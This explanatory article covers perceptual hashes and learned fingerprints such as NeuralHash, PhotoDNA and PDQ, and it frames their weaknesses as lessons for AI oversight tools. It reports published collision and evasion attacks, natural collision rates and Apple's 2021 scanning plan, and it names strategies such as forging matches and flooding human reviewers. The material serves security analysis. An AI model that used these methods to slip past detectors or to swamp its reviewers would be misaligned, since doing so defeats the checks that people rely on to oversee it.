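# Adversarial collisions in learned fingerprints and what they imply for AI oversight tools

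## What is a learned fingerprint, and what counts as breaking one?

A learned fingerprint is a short code that a trained neural network computes from a file, usually an image, so that similar files get similar codes. A service that holds the codes of a million known images can check every new upload against them without keeping the images. Learned fingerprints are a type of perceptual hash, a code meant to stay the same, or nearly the same, when someone changes a file in ways a person would overlook, such as shrinking a picture or saving it in another format. Search engines use perceptual hashes to find copies of a picture, database operators use them to remove duplicates, and online platforms use them to catch pirated clips, terrorist videos and known child sexual abuse material.

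People who oversee AI systems now rely on much the same tools. Most of these tools use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from inputs so that similar inputs lie close together. To tell whether a picture came from an image generator, a company can look up the picture's fingerprint in a registry of pictures the generator has produced. Teams that assemble training data compare embeddings to remove duplicates and banned material, and researchers who suspect that a model has memorized its training data measure how close its outputs are to items in that data. Concept detectors use an embedding, or a model's internal activity, to tell whether an idea is present, such as violence in a photograph. All of these checks assume that inputs with similar numbers are themselves similar. Researchers have broken that assumption for fingerprints, often with little effort.

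### Exact hashes and forgiving ones

A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short code, the hash. In a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a 256-bit hash that begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. For all practical purposes, two files with the same SHA-256 hash are identical. That makes cryptographic hashes excellent for detecting tampering but nearly useless for recognising a resized picture.

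Perceptual hashes don't scramble their input as cryptographic hashes do, so similar pictures get similar hashes. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simple example. The function turns the picture grey, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and records one bit for each square according to whether it is brighter or darker than the average. Resizing the picture barely changes those 25 bits. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009 and which many platforms use to detect child abuse images, also divides the picture into squares but records the strength of the edges in them. Other functions break the image into waves and keep the low-frequency ones. A learned fingerprint replaces these hand-written rules with a neural network.

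A perceptual hash compares whole pictures, so a match does not prove that they show the same object. Ofcom points out that two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of one hamburger should not.

### How NeuralHash turns a photograph into 96 bits

Apple built NeuralHash to find known images of child sexual abuse in photos being uploaded to iCloud. It announced the plan in August 2021, paused it after protests over privacy and security, and cancelled it in December 2022. The function stayed on Apple devices, where researchers can extract and run it, and it has become the usual test case for learned fingerprints. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), NeuralHash is meant to give a slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white copy the same hash as the original, and to give different images different hashes.

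The computation first resizes the photograph to a square of 360 by 360 pixels and rescales each colour value to between −1 and 1. The result is 388,800 numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network, a neural network that detects small local patterns and combines them into larger ones, then reduces these to an embedding of 128 numbers.

Next, the function multiplies the embedding by a fixed 128 by 96 matrix. Each column of the matrix gives the weights for one sum of the embedding's 128 numbers, so the result is 96 weighted sums. The function then keeps only the sign of each sum, writing 1 for positive and 0 for negative. These 96 bits, in order, are the NeuralHash.

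An embedding of 128 numbers is a point in 128-dimensional space, and each column of the matrix defines a flat boundary that divides this space in two. The corresponding bit records which side the point is on. If the boundaries run in random directions, the chance that a given boundary separates two points is proportional to the angle between them as seen from the origin. The chance is zero for points in the same direction and one half for points at a right angle. Images whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction should therefore share nearly all their bits.

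Apple used a contrastive method to train the network to make the embeddings of copies point the same way. The training program takes an image, makes an altered copy that a person would still call the same picture, and adjusts the network to move the two embeddings closer together. It also pairs the image with a different one and adjusts the network to push those two embeddings apart. After many adjustments, the embeddings of copies tend to be close together, while those of different images tend to be far apart. The program trains the network only on the pairs it happens to draw, so good results on those pairs don't guarantee good results on images unlike them or on edits that someone chose to defeat the network.

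### A toy fingerprint with three bits

Shrink the embedding to two numbers and the boundaries become lines on a sheet of paper. Take three lines through the origin, each given by its normal, the arrow at right angles to the line that points to the side where the bit is 1. With the normal (1,0), the bit is 1 when the first number is positive. With (0,1), it is 1 when the second number is positive. With (1,−1), it is 1 when the first number is larger than the second. Four images then get these codes:

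| Image | Embedding | First number minus second | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.20 | 110 |
| Light edit of the original | (0.62, 0.78) | −0.16 | 110 |
| Stronger edit of the original | (0.72, 0.70) | 0.02 | 111 |
| Unrelated image | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.80 | 110 |

The light edit keeps its code, as intended. The stronger edit just crosses the diagonal line, which changes one bit of its code. The unrelated image gets the same code as the original. This is a collision, in which two inputs that a person would call different have matching codes.

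The embedding separates these images reasonably well. The stronger edit is 0.16 from the original, and the unrelated image is 0.51 away, more than three times as far. The problem comes from using only the signs, because a point that barely crosses a line then counts the same as one far beyond it. Every point in the wedge between the diagonal and the vertical axis gets the code 110, however wide the wedge is.

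The example is also flawed because two of the eight three-bit codes, 100 and 011, can never occur. If the first number is positive and the second negative, the first is always larger, and if the signs are swapped, the second is always larger. The third bit is therefore partly redundant. With 96 random boundaries in 128 dimensions, every combination of bits has its own region, so the geometry doesn't rule out any code. Whether real photographs spread evenly over those regions has to be measured.

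With longer codes, a system can tolerate a few differing bits. The usual measure of difference is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codes differ. Between 110 and 111 it is one. Suppose 96 lines in random directions cross the sheet instead of three. The light edit, about 1.6 degrees away from the original as seen from the origin, would then differ from it in about one bit on average. The stronger edit, at 9 degrees, would differ in about five bits, and the unrelated image, at 31 degrees, in about sixteen. The system's operator has to pick a matching threshold, the largest distance at which two codes count as the same item. A threshold of eight bits would usually match both edits to the original and exclude the unrelated image.

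Choosing a threshold means trading false positives, which are matches between items a person would call different, against false negatives, which are failures to match an item with its own copy. Raising the threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, and lowering it does the reverse. Ofcom notes that the right setting depends on the use, since a missed copy is sometimes worse than a false alarm. Outsiders must partly guess at the best setting for PhotoDNA, because Microsoft hasn't disclosed its threshold or how it measures distance.

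Apple also used "match threshold" for something else, the number of matching photographs an account must contain before Apple's servers can decrypt anything about them. In its security review of the system, Apple (2021) expected to set that number at 30. The company assumed that as many as one innocent photograph in a million might match by accident, and reasoned that 30 such matches in one library were almost impossible. That reasoning doesn't hold if somebody makes the matching pictures on purpose.

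### Ways to break a fingerprint

*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) defines a natural collision as one between inputs that nobody modified to make their codes match, such as two photographs straight from the camera. *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions* (Dwyer, 2021) reported cases from a large public collection of pictures two weeks after Apple's announcement. A forced collision is one that somebody makes by deliberately altering an input.

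Most forced collisions of practical interest are second preimages, in which the attacker makes an input whose code matches that of one particular other input, rather than finding any two that match. A collision produces a false accusation only when one of the two codes belongs to a banned item. A collision between two holiday photographs harms nobody, because neither is in the database. An attacker who wants to frame someone therefore has to match a code in the database, which is why many published attacks need a copy of the hash function, or at least one code or image from the database. Ofcom also describes the reverse attack, in which someone who can submit items to the database first alters a banned picture so that its code matches that of an innocent target.

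Evasion has the opposite aim, which is to alter an input so that it no longer matches the item it copies. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, uses the word more broadly for any input that an attacker modifies to change a model's decision, which would include forced collisions. For fingerprints, the distinction is useful because the two attacks harm different people. Evasion lets a banned picture through, whereas a forced collision can put an innocent person under suspicion or overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms.

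Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also list as a requirement that nobody should be able to reconstruct an image from its code. But a code that tolerates small changes to an image has to preserve some information about how the image looks, and researchers have trained networks to redraw a rough likeness from the code alone. This is a serious flaw for a database of abuse images, although it does not by itself cause a wrong match.

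All of these definitions depend on what "a person would call different", and people can disagree about borderline cases. Apple described NeuralHash as a way to tell whether one image is really the same as another after resizing, cropping or a change of format. By that standard, two frames from a burst of shots are different images. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who tested NeuralHash on celebrity portraits, counted two portraits in almost the same pose as similar. When they could not decide whether a matching pair was similar, they treated the match as legitimate, which could lower their count of false positives but not raise it.

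### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on the attacker's access. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. For fingerprints, the practical distinction is whether the attacker has the network itself or sees at most the resulting codes or decisions.

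Everyone had white-box access to NeuralHash's network because Apple put the same function in the operating system of every device. Apple presented this as a safeguard, since outside researchers could confirm that the software did what the company promised. But attackers could also get the network and the matrix. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted both from an iPhone, but their collision search was black-box. They fed in photographs and compared the codes, without using the inner workings of either component.

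PhotoDNA blurs this boundary. Microsoft never published the algorithm, but leaked code lets anyone compute PhotoDNA codes without knowing the mathematics behind them. Apple's NeuralHash became a similar case when a new version appeared on Mac computers around the end of 2023. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could run it from the files on the device, but nobody had reverse-engineered it when they wrote their paper.

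Ofcom calls secrecy a conundrum because perceptual hashing resists attack best when every component stays secret, but public scrutiny could help engineers reduce the natural errors. Secrecy also may not last, since an attacker who can choose inputs and observe outputs may be able to infer how the function works.

### How many tries an ideal hash should take

Any 96-bit image hash must have collisions, because it has only 2^96 codes, while there are 2^3,110,400 possible pictures of 360 by 360 pixels with 256 levels for each colour value. Cryptographic hashes must have collisions too, since their inputs also outnumber their outputs. A hash is stronger when it takes more work to find a collision.

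The benchmark is an ideal hash, which sets each new image's 96 bits as if by tossing a fair coin for each one. The probability that two given images match is then 1 in 2^96. But someone who hashes many images compares each with all the others, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of images. The birthday paradox works the same way. In a room of 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of matching.

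N images form N(N−1)/2 pairs, or roughly N²/2. Multiplying by the chance that a given pair matches, 1 in 2^96, gives about N²/2^97 expected matching pairs. At N = 2^48, that is one half, and the chance of at least one collision is about 39 percent. Raising the chance to 50 percent takes about 18 percent more images, an increase of some 50 trillion. The birthday bound is the rule of thumb that an ideal n-bit hash yields its first collision after about 2^(n/2) evaluations. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give 2^48 for NeuralHash, which is about 281 trillion images. Hashing that many at a million a second would take about nine years.

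The birthday paradox doesn't make a second preimage easier to find, because only pairs that include the chosen target count. Against an ideal 96-bit hash, the attacker needs on the order of 2^96 tries, which the security blog Educated Guesswork calls impractically large. The same machine would need about 2.5 quadrillion years. Scanning photographs against a database falls between finding any colliding pair and matching one chosen target. If the database holds a million codes, an innocent photograph has about one chance in 2^76 of matching any of them.

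Those figures assume that only identical codes match. Each bit of difference the system tolerates helps it recognise edited copies but also makes unrelated images more likely to match. About 146 billion codes lie within eight bits of any given 96-bit code, so under the eight-bit rule from the toy example, the chance that two unrelated images match rises from 1 in 2^96 to roughly 1 in 2^59. The birthday bound drops from 281 trillion images to about 740 million, fewer than the users of a large platform can upload in a few days.

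The bound also assumes that the hash's bits are evenly distributed and independent. A real function whose bits are biased towards 0 or 1, or correlated with each other, collides as often as a shorter ideal hash would, and the length of that shorter hash is called the function's effective hash length. Finally, the bound counts blind guesses, but an attacker with white-box access doesn't need to guess, because they can calculate how the embedding responds to a change in each pixel.

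## How easily can a false match or a missed match be forced?

Researchers with a copy of NeuralHash have altered nine in ten photographs to match an unrelated item in a database. In a test of 10,000 photographs, they altered every one so that it no longer matched its original. Researchers have since done much the same to PhotoDNA, which contains no neural network. The harm depends partly on the checks used alongside the fingerprint, and Apple had planned several.

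### The NeuralHash episode of August 2021

Apple announced its plan to scan photos bound for iCloud in the first week of August 2021. The comparison would run on the iPhone, but encryption would hide the result from the phone. Once an account passed a threshold number of matches, Apple employees would look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If the copies showed abuse, the employees would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

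Apple published its review of possible attacks on its system for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on 13 August, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). In the review, Apple added a safeguard it had not announced at first. It would use a second perceptual hash on its own servers to reject innocent pictures altered to collide with a banned one. So Apple was planning for forced collisions before anyone outside the company had shown one in NeuralHash.

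On 17 or 18 August 2021 (reports differ), a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of Apple's NeuralHash. He had found it hidden in iOS 14.3, an iPhone operating system already in use, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Within hours another user, Cory Cornelius, posted the first collision, an image with the same NeuralHash as a photograph of a dog. The early colliding images looked like noise, but on 19 August a reader commenting on Schneier's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) noted that people had gone from noise to something close to a photograph in 24 hours. By early September a website was showing pictures of kittens that all had the same NeuralHash as one picture of a dog.

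Apple answered that the developers had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash rather than the final one, and that it had never meant to keep the algorithm secret. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected any collisions in the generic version to exist in the final one too. Schneier, a security specialist, wrote that Apple had never seemed to consider how attackers would treat the system as a whole, which was too harsh given the review of 13 August. He also doubted that the second hash had been part of the original design, since it was not discussed in the original specification. Both men's remarks are in the blog post *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021).

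On 3 September Apple postponed the launch, saying it would take more time to "collect input and make improvements", according to Silicon Republic's *Apple postpones new features to detect child sexual abuse material* (2021). It dropped the plan in December 2022. The following year Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy, explained the decision, writing that scanning could open new routes for data thieves and lead to bulk surveillance, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). Neither reason concerns collisions, and privacy groups had objected to the plan before anyone produced one, so the episode is weak evidence that forged matches led Apple to drop it.

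### Measuring the attacks on NeuralHash

The collisions of August 2021 were single examples, so they showed that an attack can work but not how often it does. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues measured those rates in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), which they presented at the FAccT 2022 conference. They had white-box access because they extracted the network and the matrix from a Mac. They used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of a database of abuse images. They then took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and tried to change each one as little as possible while making its 96-bit code identical to that of a dog photograph.

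The attacks succeeded with 90.81 percent of the photographs, and the successful ones took about 1,200 rounds of small adjustments on average. Someone guessing blindly against an ideal 96-bit hash would need about 4 × 10^24 tries to hit any of 20,580 codes. White-box access therefore removes practically all the protection the code's length seems to offer.

The altered photographs still looked much like the originals, averaging 0.96 on a standard measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical. Most contained patches of colour that were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice, so a recipient would usually see an ordinary photograph with slight blemishes. The team expected more tuning and a careful choice of pictures to improve both the success rate and the appearance.

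An attack counted as a success if the photograph matched any dog, even one not chosen beforehand. This is the right criterion for framing a person, since a match with any banned item is enough. It does not measure how often an attacker could match one specific code, which would matter if the attacker knew only one entry in a database.

Evasion was even easier. With white-box access, Struppek and colleagues changed the codes of all 10,000 photographs by making almost invisible edits to the images. Two more restricted versions of the attack succeeded in 99.95 and 98.21 percent of cases. However, the 100 percent success rate counts a change to one of the code's 96 bits as a success. That is enough to defeat a system that accepts only identical codes, as Apple's did, but a system that tolerated eight differing bits would still have recognised many of those pictures.

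The team therefore repeated the attack with stricter targets, up to a change in more than half of the bits. The success rate remained 100 percent, and similarity to the original fell only to 0.96 on average. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about half of their bits if the bits were random, so no usable matching threshold would have caught the copies that met the strictest target.

Some evasion requires no access to the model. The same study measured how ordinary edits, available in any image editor, affected the NeuralHash codes of nearly 1.3 million photographs. Some edits had little effect, but others changed more than a third of the bits on average. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks could therefore hide a picture from NeuralHash, though they would have to alter it more than a white-box attacker would.

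In the last experiment, Struppek and colleagues tested whether a code reveals anything about the picture it came from. They trained a small network to guess, from the 96 bits alone, which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. It was right 4.34 percent of the time, against 0.1 percent for random guessing. With 85 broader categories, it was right 8.76 percent of the time, against about 1.2 percent by chance. It did best on screenshots of websites, which it identified about half the time. Someone with a single code could therefore learn little about the photograph, but someone with thousands of codes from the same phone might learn what sort of pictures its owner keeps.

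### Attacks on hand-designed hashes

The attacks above resemble ones researchers have known about for years, in which tiny changes to an image make a neural network misclassify it. Comparing NeuralHash with PhotoDNA and PDQ, whose rules people wrote by hand, helps show whether NeuralHash is weak simply because it is a neural network. PhotoDNA produces a code of 144 numbers, and PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, produces one of 256 bits.

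Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, in *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), tried to force false matches in both PDQ and PhotoDNA. They used Facebook's public implementation of PDQ and a leaked program for PhotoDNA, and treated each as a black box that takes in a picture and returns its code. Their attacker knows the code of a banned picture but has never seen the picture. They drew 30 random pairs of photographs from ImageNet and tried to make the first picture in each pair match the second.

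The attack on PDQ succeeded for all 30 pairs and took about three hours per pair. A run against PhotoDNA took about four hours. The paper's main account reports 17 successes out of 30 for PhotoDNA, but a table comparing several versions of the attack reports between 25 and 27.

These rates depend on the matching threshold, which the team had to choose for itself. It compared 157 clearly different photographs with one another and set the threshold just below the smallest distance it found. For PDQ, this meant that two codes could differ in up to 90 of their 256 bits and still match. This threshold is so loose that even if PDQ's bits were perfectly random, two unrelated pictures would match about once in a million comparisons. A platform with a million banned codes would get roughly one false match for every innocent upload, so no large platform could use PDQ with this threshold.

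A stricter threshold makes the attack on PDQ harder to hide but does not stop it. When Prokos and colleagues ran the attack longer, they could produce identical codes, but only by adding heavy visible noise to the image. Close matches on PhotoDNA required less visible change. In one example, they reduced the distance from about 6,000 to 342, far below their threshold of 1,800, and the picture deteriorated only slightly.

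They also altered a photograph of a boat so that PhotoDNA no longer matched it to the original, though it still looked the same. They assumed even less access for this attack, only a yes or no answer to whether two pictures match, and it took under an hour. They gave examples but did not report a success rate.

Researchers disagree about how well black-box evasion works. Imperial College London's summary of work presented in 2022 concludes that an attacker with only black-box access can alter an image so that it escapes detection. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash and found that all three resist such attacks under realistic limits on distortion. Much of the dispute is about how much damage to a picture an attacker would accept. Someone hiding an illegal picture may tolerate visible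 flaws, but someone planting a forged match wants the picture to look innocent. The 2024 paper does not contradict the white-box results, and it did not test forced matches.

In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, which gave the first mathematical description of a function that produces the same codes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. With it, they could make two different pictures share the same code, match a picture to a code chosen in advance, and make a copy escape detection with little visible change. The attacks had success rates at or near 100 percent and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. The researchers also recovered rough shapes of a picture from its code, which contradicts Microsoft's assurance that nobody can reverse PhotoDNA.

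The attacks work on the real PhotoDNA as well as on the reconstruction. CyberInsider reported that Microsoft confirmed at least some of them affect the version now in use.

### How much of the blame belongs to learning

The results so far compare as follows. All four rows concern forced matches.

| Study | Function | Attacker's access | Success rate | Effort per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash (learned) | White-box | 90.81% of 10,000, identical codes | About 1,200 rounds |
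| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ (hand-designed) | Codes only | 30 of 30, loose threshold | About 3 hours |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA (hand-designed) | Codes only | 17 to 27 of 30, near matches | About 4 hours |
| Deryck and colleagues | PhotoDNA (hand-designed) | White-box | Close to 100%, identical codes or near matches | Seconds or minutes |

In 2023 the evidence seemed to favour hand-written rules over neural networks. Prokos and colleagues wrote that PhotoDNA and PDQ, which use hand-written rules, were harder to attack than NeuralHash because an attacker could not directly calculate how changing each pixel would affect the code. That calculation is routine for a neural network such as NeuralHash, since it is also used in training. For PhotoDNA, the researchers had to estimate the effect by trial and error, which took hours.

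Deryck and colleagues removed most of that difference. Their mathematical description shows that PhotoDNA is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate the effect of each small change. It is also piecewise linear, so within limits the code changes in proportion to changes in the pixels. The earlier attack took hours largely because the attackers did not know how PhotoDNA works.

A developer therefore could not expect to escape the weakness by replacing a neural network with hand-written rules, because both kinds of function share the structure that lets pictures collide. Learning does make attacks easier, since standard software for training networks also supplies most of what a white-box attack requires. For PhotoDNA, which is hand-written, someone first had to work out the mathematics, and that didn't happen until 17 years after its release.

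The functions can't be ranked precisely from the table, because the studies used different pictures and different definitions of a match, and none of the three tried to force matches in all the functions with equal access and effort. PDQ may well be the most robust, since the pictures forged against it looked the worst, although a white-box attack might change that.

### Apple's replies and Rescorla's argument

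Eric Rescorla thought the first public collision changed very little. In *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on his blog Educated Guesswork, he argued that forgery and evasion were obvious risks from the start, and that Apple had built its system with imperfect but real countermeasures. He was surprised only that a version of NeuralHash was already on people's phones.

His argument rests on the difference between a fingerprint and the system around it. All of Apple's protections against forged matches lay outside NeuralHash, so breaking NeuralHash did not automatically break them. By the same reasoning, a tool that blocks an upload or drops a picture from a training set because of a match, with no further check, has no protection beyond the fingerprint itself.

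Rescorla saw no way for Apple to counter evasion without making NeuralHash secret, which would have undercut its promise that outsiders could inspect the system. He did not think this mattered much, because Apple scanned only photos bound for iCloud and anyone could avoid the scan by turning that service off. Later measurements support his first point, but the second holds only while scanning is optional. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe proposals in the European Union and the UK to scan content on people's devices before encryption, and users could not simply switch off a mandatory scan. Evasion would then be the obvious way around it, and Struppek and colleagues expect evasion to be almost always possible when the network runs on the attacker's own device.

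No one could directly test Apple's reply that the developers had broken only a generic version, because Apple did not launch a final one. The closest thing to a test came when Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran their search for natural collisions on the newer NeuralHash model on Macs and reached the same conclusions as before. That model's internals were still secret when they wrote, which protected it from white-box attacks, but the old model had the same protection until a single developer exposed its internals.

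Apple also kept the database of banned codes secret so that forgers would not know which codes to match. Rescorla pointed out that anyone who holds a banned picture can compute its code with the public copy of NeuralHash, so some codes would leak. The secrecy still helps against an ordinary prankster, who would have to obtain illegal material first, but not against people who already collect it.

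The database itself could also contain planted entries. Apple meant to include only codes that at least two child-safety organisations, in countries with different governments, had submitted independently. That rule makes it hard for one government to add a political picture. It offers less protection against a banned picture that someone has altered to match an innocent one, as Prokos and colleagues point out, because both organisations would have good reason to list the altered picture.

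Apple designed the second hash on its servers to catch deliberate forgeries. A forged picture would have to match the same banned item under two different functions, and the attacker could neither inspect nor query the second. Rescorla called it a good idea but was unsure how robust it would be. It helps only if pictures that collide under NeuralHash rarely also collide under the second hash, and two functions with a similar structure might fail on the same pictures. He suggested that Apple publish figures on the overlap.

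The limited evidence mostly favours Apple. The software company Roboflow ran the first colliding pair through CLIP, a network that relates images to words, and CLIP distinguished the two pictures. But this was only one pair, and its maker had not tried to fool CLIP. Prokos and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained one network to imitate PhotoDNA and another to imitate PDQ, then attacked the imitations. None of the 30 resulting forgeries worked on the real function. An attacker without access to a function may therefore have little success using an imitation to produce forgeries.

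Secrecy protects a hash only until someone obtains a copy. PhotoDNA stayed confidential for about eleven years, until someone extracted a copy from forensic software in 2020. A hash that never left Apple's servers would be harder to leak than a program licensed to many companies. No outsider has been able to test Apple's second hash, so its strength is unknown.

The threshold of about 30 matching photos protects much less against forgery than against accidental matches. Apple had found only three false matches when it compared 100 million innocent photographs with the database. But at the success rate that Struppek and colleagues measured, an attacker would need only about 33 ordinary photographs to produce 30 forgeries. Getting them all into the victim's iCloud library would be harder, as Apple's defenders pointed out in 2021. Apple's estimate of accidental matches also needs rechecking,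 because the company has now reproduced the natural collisions that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported.

The remaining safeguard is human review. Apple said that a reviewer who saw a harmless picture would neither disable the account nor file a report. No later study has shown a forged match getting past this check, and it is hard to see how a plainly harmless picture could. Rescorla agreed that review would probably prevent most false reports to the police, but he worried about the volume of matches to review. Forged matches are easy to produce but slow to check, so an attacker could try to overwhelm the reviewers instead of deceiving them.

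Review can also harm innocent people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that verification and appeals on platforms that use PhotoDNA can take a long time, and a user may lose access to an account and everything stored in it in the meantime. Apple's design was better in this respect because it required review before an account was suspended.

Prokos and colleagues raise a deeper objection about services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient are supposed to be able to read a message. A forged match on such a service can expose a private picture to the company's staff, who could already see it on an ordinary platform. Someone with access to the match reports could send an altered picture to a group of activists and learn who passes it on, even if every reviewer correctly decides that the picture is harmless. Prokos and colleagues consider such insiders plausible,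 since in 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia.

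## How often do fingerprints fail when nobody attacks them?

When nobody attacks it, NeuralHash very rarely gives two unrelated snapshots the same code. It makes this mistake with portraits about 300 times as often. In one large test, it also gave different codes to most of the portraits it should have matched. Whether these error rates would put innocent people under suspicion depends on the size of the database, the number of photos in a library and how similar those photos are.

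### Two hundred thousand portraits

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on 202,599 celebrity portraits from the public CelebA collection and on the same number of pictures without people. They looked for identical codes and inspected the matching images by eye. Twelve pairs of clearly different portraits had identical codes. The first such collision came after about 2^16 evaluations, or some 70,000 images, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need about 281 trillion. The pictures without people produced no false matches.

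The researchers chose faces because they are common in both abuse images and the photos on people's phones. They also blurred the portraits, because people who share abuse images may blur faces to hide the perpetrators. Under heavy blur, 588 images shared a code with another image, up from 24.

Pictures without people can also collide, although none of those tested did. In 2021, Dwyer of Roboflow searched 1.43 million ImageNet pictures and found two colliding pairs, a nail with a ski and a hatchet with a nematode worm. (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their own natural collisions in NeuralHash as the first, but Dwyer's came earlier.) Dwyer's pictures form about a trillion pairs, so roughly one pair in 500 billion collided. At that rate, a set of 202,599 pictures would contain 0.04 colliding pairs on average, so we would expect to find none.

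NeuralHash also missed many matches it should have made. CelebA contains at least 4,629 portraits that duplicate or closely resemble another, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found only 1,559 matches among them. They report that NeuralHash missed 64.7 percent, although their counts give 66 percent. They counted a match only when two codes were identical, so a system that tolerated a few differing bits would miss fewer. Some of the similar portraits are also separate photographs taken in almost the same pose, and Apple never promised that NeuralHash would match those.

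Apple acknowledged the issues and told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their results and was looking into solutions. The newer NeuralHash model on Macs also produced 12 false matches among the unblurred portraits and more than 1,000 among the heavily blurred ones.

### Effective hash length

NeuralHash's codes are 96 bits long, but its effective hash length on the portraits is about 30.7 bits, meaning that it collided about as often as an ideal 30.7-bit hash would. The 202,599 portraits form about 20.5 billion pairs, and 12 of those pairs collided, or about one in 1.7 billion. An ideal hash of n bits gives two images the same code with probability 1 in 2^n, and 2^30.7 is about 1.7 billion.

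Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel count colliding images rather than pairs. If q of N images share a code with a different image, and q is small compared with N, their formula reduces to

n′ ≈ log₂(N(N − 1) / q) = log₂(202,599 × 202,598 / 24) ≈ 30.7

Heavy blur reduces the effective length to 26 bits. Dwyer's two pairs imply about 39 bits for ImageNet pictures, though an estimate from two events is very rough. The effective length therefore depends on both the function and the pictures, so a single figure for NeuralHash would mean little.

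Lopsided bits account for some of the lost effective length. If a bit is 1 for 80 percent of portraits, two portraits agree on it with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, instead of 50 percent. In a sample of 30,000 portraits, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35 percent or more than 65 percent of the time. No bit was that lopsided for pictures without people. But if lopsidedness were the only fault, the first collision among portraits would have taken about 2^43.5 evaluations, equivalent to an effective length of about 86 bits.

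The other 55 or so bits are lost because the bits depend on one another, like the partly redundant third bit in the toy fingerprint. Two independent, balanced bits agree half the time. Among portraits, about 14 percent of bit pairs agreed less than 40 percent or more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for pictures without people. Portraits share a layout, with a face in the middle and hair above it, so a network that responds to layout will tend to set groups of bits together.

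Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested the approximation that a flawed 96-bit hash behaves like an ideal shorter one. For the blurred portraits, the predicted number of collisions closely followed the observed number as the set grew. The unblurred set had too few collisions for a direct check, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only 56 of the 96 bits, and the prediction held there too.

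### Checking one photo library against a database

Two random portraits match with a probability of about 6 in 10 billion, but a scanner compares each photo with every entry in a database. If the database holds a million entries, and all of them resemble the CelebA portraits, about one in 1,700 innocent portraits will match at least one entry.

Nobody outside has published the size of the database Apple would have used. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, cites a figure of 300,000 images from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that lists known abuse images. According to Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has shared over nine million hashes. Apple's rule that two organisations must submit each entry would have made its own list shorter than theirs. The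 size matters a great deal for a library of 10,000 portraits:

| Entries in the database | Chance that one portrait matches falsely | Expected false matches in the library | Chance of 30 or more, if matches are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 in 5,800 | 1.7 | practically zero |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,700 | about 6 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 9 million | 1 in 190 | about 52 | over 99 percent |

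With a million entries, the owner of the library can expect about six false matches. Apple's servers could decrypt matches only once there were 30, and the chance of reaching 30 by accident is one in a trillion. But the protection weakens quickly as the library grows, and for 20,000 portraits that chance rises to a few in a million.

Apple used the same kind of calculation to set its threshold. It assumed one false match per million photos and aimed for less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging an account. Those figures imply a library of about 5.8 million photos, which Apple meant to be larger than any customer's. If the photos are portraits and the database holds a million similar portraits, a library of about 10,000 photos has the same risk.

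These calculations assume that photos match independently of one another. But real libraries contain bursts of nearly identical frames and dozens of pictures of one child in one room. If one frame collides with a database entry, similar frames may well collide with the same entry, since a fingerprint is designed to give similar pictures similar codes. Steinebach saw a related effect in PhotoDNA, where photographs from one series had unusually close codes.

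Suppose the 10,000 portraits consist of 1,000 bursts, each with ten frames that share a code. The expected number of false matches is still about six, but they come in groups of ten, so three falsely matched bursts are enough to reach 30. The chance of that is about 2 percent. This example exaggerates the problem, because NeuralHash often gives nearly identical portraits different codes, and Apple could have counted several matches with one database entry as one. But it shows that the one-in-a-trillion figure depends heavily on false matches being independent.

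None of this arithmetic applies to matches that an attacker forces. Rescorla called Apple's procedure fairly reasonable for accidental matches but useless against an adversary, in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*.

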